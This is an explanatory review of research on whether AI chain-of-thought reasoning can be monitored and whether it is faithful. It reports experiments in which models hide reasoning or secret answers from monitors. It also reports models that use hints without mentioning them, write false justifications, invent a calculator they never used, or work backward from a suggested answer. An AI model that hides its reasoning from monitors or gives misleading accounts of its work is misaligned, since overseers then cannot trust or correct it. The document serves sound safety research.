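Earlier researchers had slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues suspected that the hints were too easy, since a model that reads "the answer is C" has nothing to work out. They replaced such hints with ones that needed calculation. For example, the number of the right option might be the remainder when 37 × 14 + 9 is divided by 4. The model has to find that 37 × 14 is 518, that adding 9 gives 527, and that the remainder is 3. When models used hints too hard to work out in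 a single pass, their reasoning almost always revealed that they had done so.

The researchers then tried to get models to hide what they were doing, but the models managed it only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) later reported cases in which a model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer but still left out something that had influenced that answer.

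OpenAI ran a similar test on Astra, with much harder problems. It gave the model ordinary programming jobs, each with a secret mathematics problem whose answer the model had to hide in the code. Astra normally writes between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens on such problems. Under these conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions noticed every time. OpenAI concluded that if harmful reasoning is complex enough to need a chain of thought, Astra probably cannot carry it out without its monitors detecting it.

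That is good evidence that long calculations leave traces even in a very capable model that is trying to hide them. The test favoured the monitor, though, because OpenAI had told it to look for any irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming job. A plan to sabotage the same program would involve the same sort of reasoning as the legitimate work, so it would be harder to pick out.

The traces can also appear outside the chain of thought. An AI agent writes commands for other software and reads the results, and all of this text can carry information from one pass to the next. In another OpenAI test, Astra was instructed to attack a decoy system and told that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some of the successful attacks contained only commands, with no chain of thought. A monitor that could also see the commands caught every attack. The argument from necessity therefore supports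 monitoring everything a model writes more than it supports monitoring only the reasoning.

### Forty minutes of mathematics without writing

Korbak and colleagues recommended measuring how well models reason without writing anything down. AISI now does this with problems from mathematics competitions. It estimates how long each problem would take a strong student and has the model answer immediately. The result is a time horizon, which is how long a strong student would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. The model itself takes far less time.

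Astra's time horizon is about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before it exceeded about 6 minutes. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives these figures from AISI's December 2026 findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in their paper on the same findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

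OpenAI's system card from September includes an earlier AISI estimate of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had little time for that round of tests and warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure. Competition problems and their solutions circulate widely, and a model trained on a problem can recall the answer without solving it.

An independent estimate makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and put the horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few hard enough to reveal its limit. It did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several consecutive steps, including visual puzzles and questions that require looking up one item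 to find the next. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that time horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

A 40-minute mathematics problem is not equivalent to 40 minutes of planning a crime or running a company. The student spends much of that time writing out algebra and trying approaches that fail, while the network may recognise the type of problem and go almost straight to the method. The network also gets half of the problems at this level wrong. A plan that depended on solving three of them would succeed about one time in eight, if the chances were independent.

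Still, many decisions that an overseer cares about are much easier than a competition problem. The office assistant that splits a 900-dollar purchase into two orders only needs to notice that 450 is less than 500. Long before Astra, models could probably do that without writing it down, and when they did write it down, it was out of habit. The argument from necessity now also fails to cover a lot of work that people would call difficult.

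### Running the layers again

Engineers can also raise the limit by changing the network. All language models do some latent reasoning, meaning multi-step computation that stays in the activations. Adding layers allows more of it, but each new layer adds weights that have to be stored. Recurrent depth avoids this by reusing the same layers.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes about model design, explained the method in September 2026 using several published models. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer network. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. An experimental model from 2025 lets whoever runs it choose the number of loops. It has two layers at each end and four in the middle that repeat, so 64 loops give a depth of 260. Its scores on a test of common sense levelled off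 after about eight loops, but its scores on the GSM8K word problems and on programming kept improving with more.

Another study that Raschka describes compared memory with reasoning. Looping barely changed how much information a model of a given size could store, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems. The serial-depth argument predicts both findings, because extra depth helps when one step depends on the result of another but does little for storing or recalling separate facts.

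Recurrent depth raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A network that runs its layers twice can do twice as many operations in a row, but it will still have to write out steps for a long enough problem. Each loop also takes as much computation as the same number of new layers would. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop helped somewhat, but not enough to justify the extra computation. Developers still have a commercial reason to use loops, since a September 2026 study estimated that looped models needed 7% to 18% less computation in training to reach the same quality.

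Feeding activations from one token to the next is a more serious threat to the argument. In the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, each forward pass starts from a mixture of the token just written and the final activations of the previous pass. Results from the top of the network can then return to the bottom without being written down. Over 1,000 tokens, a 22-layer network with this design could in principle run 22,000 layers of computation in sequence while writing only dots. Korbak and colleagues had warned that models that reason in activations might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. In tests on mathematics problems, a small model with this design wrote shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions. Nobody has established whether the shorter reasoning was also less faithful.

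Just before Astra's release, news outlets reported that it uses recurrent depth, which caused some alarm. OpenAI had not confirmed the reports when Raschka wrote, though he thought they were very likely true. OpenAI's Pachocki replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that this could describe either looping or a network with more ordinary layers. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra can do at most about twice as many operations in a row per token as GPT-4, a model from 2023, so depth alone is unlikely to explain why Astra solves so much more without writing its steps down.

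### Better prediction, less writing

Pachocki also wrote that written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI published its evidence in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. They found that some changes in architecture do improve unwritten reasoning, as does lower perplexity in the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained by reinforcement.

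Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because models that predict text better are generally more capable.

Better prediction should reduce the need for written steps, because books and articles often state a result without the working. When a text reads "17 boxes of 45 screws, a total of", a model that predicts well has to produce 765 at once, either from memory or by calculating in its activations. Training on billions of such passages rewards whatever lets the network skip the steps.

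Raschka notes a similar pattern in models that still write their reasoning. Astra reaches a given accuracy with fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna already needed 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so shorter reasoning is not in itself a sign that a model is hiding something, though it does leave less for a monitor to read.

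Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, since a model that can reason without writing may still write. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, draganover (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, drawing on evidence from several sources. The post reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written steps. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation alone cannot show how much of the effect comes from prediction itself.

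If the relationship holds, ordinary progress in training will reduce models' need for written steps even if developers avoid recurrent depth. The post proposes that every leading developer publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then estimate, before a new model is finished, how hard a task must be for the model to need written steps.

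## Does the written reasoning name what changed the answer?

A model that can reach an answer without writing its steps can also leave whatever decided the answer out of its written reasoning. Researchers look for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a cue added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic on shoppers, whose choices followed the position of the stockings but who didn't mention position when they gave their reasons.

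The researchers don't need to look inside the network, because they know what they changed. But the experiment is better evidence about averages than about single answers. Models answer with some randomness, so a model may switch to C even if the professor's remark has no effect. Suppose it switches to the hinted option on 30 questions out of 100, and would have switched on 6 of those if asked again without the remark. In those 6 cases, reasoning that leaves out the professor may be accurate.

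Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the experiment to chain of thought in 2023, before reasoning models existed. One of their cues was an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Another was a set of solved examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern, which a model could copy instead of working out the new problem. The cues changed the models' answers, and the written steps gave other reasons for the new answers. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result rules out the simplest account of chain of thought, in which the question shapes the reasoning and only the reasoning shapes the answer. That is right if the cue doesn't affect the steps, but a cue can affect them without being mentioned, for instance if the expert's suggestion leads the model to write more arguments for that answer.

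### Changing the steps instead of the question

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also from 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the model's written reasoning in four ways. Their example is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, which is 120. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after its first line and asked for the answer. In another, they put a mistake in one step, such as giving the product as 100, and let the model continue from there. If the model still answers 120, it probably did not rely on that step. In a third test, they had a language model reword the steps, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information. In the fourth, they replaced the steps with dots.

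The tests used a chat model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives results for five of those sets. Scores range from 0, if cutting or corrupting the steps never changed the answer, to 1, if it always did.

| Questions | Steps cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
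| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (primary-school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, which Ling and colleagues collected in 2017, the written steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the three sets of primary-school science questions, they changed it less than 10% of the time. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but barely changed accuracy, so a model can depend on its steps without benefiting from them. Comparing accuracy with and without a chain of thought would not have revealed that dependence.

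Rewording the steps made almost no difference to accuracy, and replacing them with dots did not help, so the model was probably not using the text as a code or merely as extra time to compute. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion. On addition problems, reasoning changed answers less often for larger models and for easier sums.

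Lanham and colleagues describe the larger models' reasoning as less faithful, but they measured only how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. A model that already has the answer may still write an accurate account of how it got there, and they note that reasoning can come after the conclusion and still be faithful. They could not separately observe what the network computed. Their results do fit the argument from necessity well, because models depended least on their written steps when the questions were easy for them.

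### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the cue experiment on reasoning models in 2025. They compare it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then checking whether the student's written reasons mention the note. Some hints were attributed to a Stanford professor, and others were placed in fake data attached to the question. One kind was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it.

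When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average considerably longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

The researchers then rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, and in most of the test scenarios its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example about which food or condition raises the risk of cancer, the hint pointed to fish. The model went further than omitting the hint, because it also wrote a long medical argument for an answer it had chosen for the reward.

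These percentages do not hold for other models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged a hint the model had used between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, averaging 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. A model's training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

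The rates also depend on how readers classify the reasoning. Suppose the text mentions that the professor suggests C, includes a promise to check this independently, and concludes with C. Readers will disagree about whether this counts as naming the cause. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on the user's opinion, some methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come entirely from the classification method.

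A keyword search in the same study found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap may instead arise because final answers are shorter and because the search also counts passages where the model mentions the hint but dismisses it. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn that there was a hint.

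Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A plausible reason for the gap is that the model has a conflict to resolve in the text only when a hint contradicts its own working, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

### Contradictions without a planted cue

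Few users put hints in their questions, so tests with planted cues don't show how often reasoning misleads in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked pairs of questions with opposite answers, without planted cues. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it reasoned that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

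Although each argument looks acceptable alone, together they suggest that something other than geography was pushing the model towards no. But models also make plain mistakes, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and the correct answer to the question it got wrong had to go against that lean.

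They tested 15 leading models of the time on 4,834 pairs. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.5% of pairs meeting the conditions. The reasoning models had much lower rates. DeepSeek R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just two such pairs when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it did slightly worse because it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit.

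The researchers considered whether reversing a question might instead change which facts the model recalls. A simple mistake about a film's release date could then produce a contradiction without any rationalisation. They think the pattern is too systematic for that, since models sometimes kept the facts fixed for one version of a question and altered them for the other. They also found partial signs of the bias inside one model before the reasoning began. This evidence favours rationalisation but doesn't rule out differences in recall.

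These rates are hard to compare with Chen and colleagues' figures of 25% and 39%. The rates count only large, repeated contradictions, as a share of all the questions asked, while the 25% and 39% are shares of the cases in which a hint changed the answer. A model can have a very low rate of contradiction and still rarely mention the hints it uses, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found that, on hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached a correct answer through a step that did not follow, and presented the result as if they had proved it. When the researchers showed the same model that step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

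### A passing remark and a direct instruction

Newer models still respond to cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including three from the Claude 4.5 family, with irrelevant details they call nudges. The implicit version of each nudge was a passing remark, for example that people had criticised one airline for its labour practices. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on the nudge and conceal having done so.

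A monitor based on GPT-5, told which nudge to look for, then read the reasoning behind each changed decision. The table shows how often it found signs of that nudge's influence.

| Task | Example of a nudge | Told to use and conceal it | Passing remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | An airline's labour practices | 62% | 16% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | A patient says that Mercury is in retrograde | 68% | 57% |
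| Hard multiple-choice questions | Correct answers in the solved examples are always in the same place | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Choosing a software library | A colleague prefers another library | 94% | 93% |

The influence was easier to find when the models were ordered to conceal something, because they tended to discuss that task as they worked on it. A remark about an airline requires no planning. In the first task, such remarks changed between 31% and 53% of a model's choices, yet the monitor found their influence in only 16% of the changed choices.

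Duzan and Stickland then added an instruction that a careful developer might use, telling the models to concentrate on practical matters such as price and timing. The models switched almost as often as before but mostly stopped discussing the nudge, and the share of switches in which the monitor detected its influence fell from 16% to 5%. A company that tells a hiring model to ignore irrelevant details could similarly get explanations that mention those details less often, while the model's decisions remain nearly as biased.

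The monitor could read only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, and these may have left out some mentions. But this does not explain the whole result, because the monitor read the raw reasoning of the other four models, and no model's rate for passing remarks was above 40% in the first task.

### Cues that take work to use

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, starts from this point in its August 2025 reply, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. Like Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, METR's researchers argue that a model does not need to write about a hint it can understand immediately. If the model does not mention such a hint, an overseer therefore learns little about whether a plan that needs written reasoning would stay hidden.

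To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues discuss a puzzle by email. A donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and the answer to the main question is 4 more than the pasta's original length in inches. The model has to work out 11 and then 15. Before the main experiment, the researchers measured how often each model could solve each clue without writing out any reasoning. They counted a clue as trivial for a model that solved it at least 99% of the time, and as requiring reasoning for a model that solved it at most 1% of the time. The three hints they copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model they tested.

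They paired the clues with math problems that had whole-number answers and that the models had failed in all ten attempts. With multiple choice, a model could have guessed correctly, so it would be unclear whether it had used the clue. Among 21,272 runs in which the clue required reasoning, they found only three where the text plausibly neither showed the work on the clue nor acknowledged using it.

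That near-perfect result depends on what counts as faithful. Given the clue "7 + 8 * 2", for example, a model might write that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then later add 7 and answer 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the text contains every step of the calculation, but it fails the stricter test because it gives a false source instead of acknowledging the clue. By the strict test, the models were not reliably faithful even on complicated clues. The relaxed sense is enough for an overseer looking for a forbidden calculation, but not for one who wants to know where the calculation came from.

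METR also had to use a prompt it calls rather unnatural to make the models use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more likely to write about the clues. But Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had reached much the same result with hints that needed arithmetic.

An automated monitor could usually tell from the reasoning that a model had used a clue, even when the clue was trivial and the reasoning didn't acknowledge it. This makes sense if the reasoning fails to solve a problem and then gives the right answer anyway. Li and colleagues urge caution about such results because, in their experiment with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the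 reasoning had added anything.

Duzan and Stickland's benchmark partly supports the reply. They broke the remark about an airline into a chain of facts. The airline operates under licence from one company, which hires a second company for its ground handling, and the second company has paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. The actual chains were longer, and their links were scattered through the prompt. On the nudges they could rewrite this way, the monitor caught 51% of the changed decisions, up from 12%, but that still left about half undetected. The chains also needed 15 links for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, compared with 6 for the other models. As models do more in a single pass, a cue has to be more complicated before it must show up in the written reasoning.

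METR's reply is convincing about elaborate plans but gives little reassurance about prejudice. A bank's model can mark down an applicant because of a postcode, and a hiring model can prefer a familiar surname, without working through a chain of facts. The easy hints are the more realistic test for decisions like these.

### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

In a second reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the cue experiment confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network computes many things in parallel, and no readable text could list them all. Reasoning that omits the professor may still be right about everything it mentions.

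The bank's model that rejected an applicant because of a postcode failed in both ways, since its written reasoning left out the postcode and included reasons that didn't affect the decision. A cue experiment detects only the first failure. To detect the second, someone has to change the stated reasons and check whether the answer changes.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small open-weight models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the reasoning texts behind hinted answers left out the hint. In another test of the same texts, they adjusted a model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. They also separated the part of a hint's effect that came through the written steps from the part that came directly from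 the prompt. Some of the effect came through the steps even when the text never mentioned the hint. Apparently, the hint changed the argument the model wrote, and that argument helped produce the answer.

Another of their experiments is less persuasive. They reasoned that if a model leaves out a hint only because its text is incomplete, it should eventually mention the hint when it answers the same question many times. With the professor's hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts close to 90% of the time. But repetition raises that figure for any model that ever mentions the hint. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. An overseer normally reads one attempt, and in this example nine out of ten attempts would leave the hint out. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints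 given as data tags or black squares beside the correct option, which the models almost never mentioned.

The distinction is sound, and it changes what a low score means. A rate of 25% means that readers should not treat a cause's absence from the text as evidence that it had no effect. Duncker gave psychologists the same advice about think-aloud protocols. The rate does not imply that three quarters of a model's reasoning is false.

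### Predicting the model's next answer

If no text can mention everything, a fairer test may be whether it helps readers predict the model's decision in a similar case, since they should predict better if they understand why it made the first one. Researchers call this simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned it into a score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

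One model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the answer, and has to predict what the first model will say about another patient who differs in one or two respects. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If the predictor is right a share *a* of the time without the explanation and a share *b* with it, then

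NSG = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 80% with them. The gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is about 33%, meaning the explanations remove a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means they made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. So the explanations seem to contain information about how the model decides that a well-informed outsider wouldn't guess. Most of these explanations were written for users, but the researchers reached the same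 conclusion with chains of thought.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve into four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve, so the principle looks like a false reason. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. However, each model answered each question only once, so chance may account for some of these reversals.

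Inconsistency also limits the score. If a model answers yes to the same question 60% of the time, no explanation can let a reader predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimated this limit for three small reasoning models. The models' chains of thought scored between 30% and 38%, about half the highest possible scores, which were between 64% and 73%.

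In the same study, reading the chain of thought lowered the predictors' accuracy by two or three points when the second case made the model change its answer. The benefit came from cases in which the answer stayed the same. A loan officer wants to know what would have changed the decision, and on that question predictions were slightly less accurate with the chain of thought than without it, at least for these three models.

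Explanations have also failed to help outside tables of data on patients and employees. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked two Qwen models to explain their unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts after the fact. The ordinary explanations did not improve predictions across five predictors. After training meant to improve the explanations, the models gave confident, specific accounts that were often wrong, and these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Mayne and colleagues' positive result may therefore hold mainly where a decision depends on a short list of known factors.

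### Checking the measures against a known reason

Many measures give different answers, and to tell which of them work, researchers need cases where they already know why the model answered as it did. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by altering what models treat as true. Suppose one copy of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A useful measure should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, which random scores would do half the time.

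They checked seven measures on questions about facts, analogies, counting and multi-step reasoning. These included simulatability, all four of Lanham and colleagues' tests, and a test similar to the cue experiment, which inserts a random word and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Each measure often did no better than guessing. Measures that recorded how much the model's confidence changed did better than those that only labelled an explanation faithful or unfaithful, probably because a small effect can shift a probability without changing the answer.

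This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a single explanation, but the test was artificial. The researchers made most of the alterations by adding a false statement to the prompt, and for the main results they supplied the explanations themselves instead of using what the models wrote. Both models were also small. A measure that fails this test could still detect differences between groups of answers, where errors partly cancel out.

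Later studies found similar problems. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested several measures on two models when it was already known which one more often acknowledged what had influenced it. One natural measure, how much the answer changes when the chain of thought is removed, ranked the two models in the wrong order. Reasoning that leads to a correct answer can also be unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of reasoning texts labeled for faithfulness, marks the reasoning behind 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) as unfaithful.

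The people who assign labels of this kind cannot see the model's computation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound for this reason, and that all existing measures are only proxies when nobody knows the model's true reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers publish scores from a range of tests covering different kinds of failure. This is sensible because a model can do well on one test and badly on another, and a single percentage would hide the difference.

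## Do the written steps match the computation inside the model?

Most tests of faithfulness change the question or the written reasoning and record how the answer changes. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, and in a few cases they have traced enough of the computation to compare it directly with what the model wrote.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They described the computation in terms of features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They mapped which features strengthened which others as the model worked out the answer.

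The network used two parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The traced computation had no step resembling carrying a one.

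The last-digit feature also helped the model predict 1995 (1959 + 36) as the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the addition.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever weights produced correct answers, with nothing in training to make its explanations match its calculations.

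Claude answered only "95", with no chain of thought, and explained the carrying afterward, when asked, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. The case shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but not that steps written before an answer are wrong. If Claude had first written "carry the 1", later passes could have used that 1, and the account might have been more accurate.

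An explanation given afterwards can also be right. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances". The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active inside the model. Suppressing them changed the most likely answer to decreased appetite, which points to a different illness. Claude named preeclampsia when explaining its answer, so its explanation was accurate on that point. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's explanations are sometimes accurate too.

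### Working forwards and backwards

The same researchers also traced reasoning that came before the answer. In one problem, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 and found it by computing the square root of 64. It still did this when the user suggested a different result.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not compute directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and concluded that Claude was probably guessing.

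In a second version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. Claude had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but its features showed that it had worked backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written working changed to reach them. A reader could check the cosine with a calculator and find that 0.8 was wrong, but couldn't tell from the written steps that Claude had derived it from the user's answer.

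These cases show that a model can carry out its written steps, make them up, or work backwards from a suggested answer to produce them. They do not show how often each happens, because the researchers chose examples on which their method worked and acknowledged that it failed on many others. The method also recovers only part of the computation. For instance, it did not show why Claude used the suggested answer at all, and it could have missed some way Claude improved its guess.

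### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Probes can be applied to thousands of answers. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple one for yes-or-no questions. It takes the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts and averages them separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and no. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

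*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The more closely the activations for a new question point in this direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". If its predictions are accurate, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any steps.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The first used a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations. In the second, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer. In the third, another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and reported which option the reasoning model had settled on, if any.

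On multiple-choice questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy grew as the text went on, so 0 means equal rates. For R1 the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions that model's text lagged behind its activations.

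Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't show this. One question asked what the term "New World Order" had meant. The probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, R1 first leaned towards an answer that would have been right in an older version of the language. At step 38 it wrote that the newer version was different, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

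These measurements establish only that the text lags behind the activations, not that the model is putting on a show for a reader, as the word "performative" suggests. They also give some support to taking expressions of doubt seriously. The abstract reports that backtracking and "aha" moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. The counts show a weaker link, with such turns making up 4.5% of the steps in ordinary responses and 2% in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. A "wait" is therefore weak evidence of real uncertainty, and the researchers found no consistent order between turns in the text and shifts in the activations.

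### The text after the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They cut off a chain of thought after each sentence, forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence *i* with the largest rise in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁, where *p*ᵢ is the confidence after sentence *i*. They left out problems the model could solve without reasoning.

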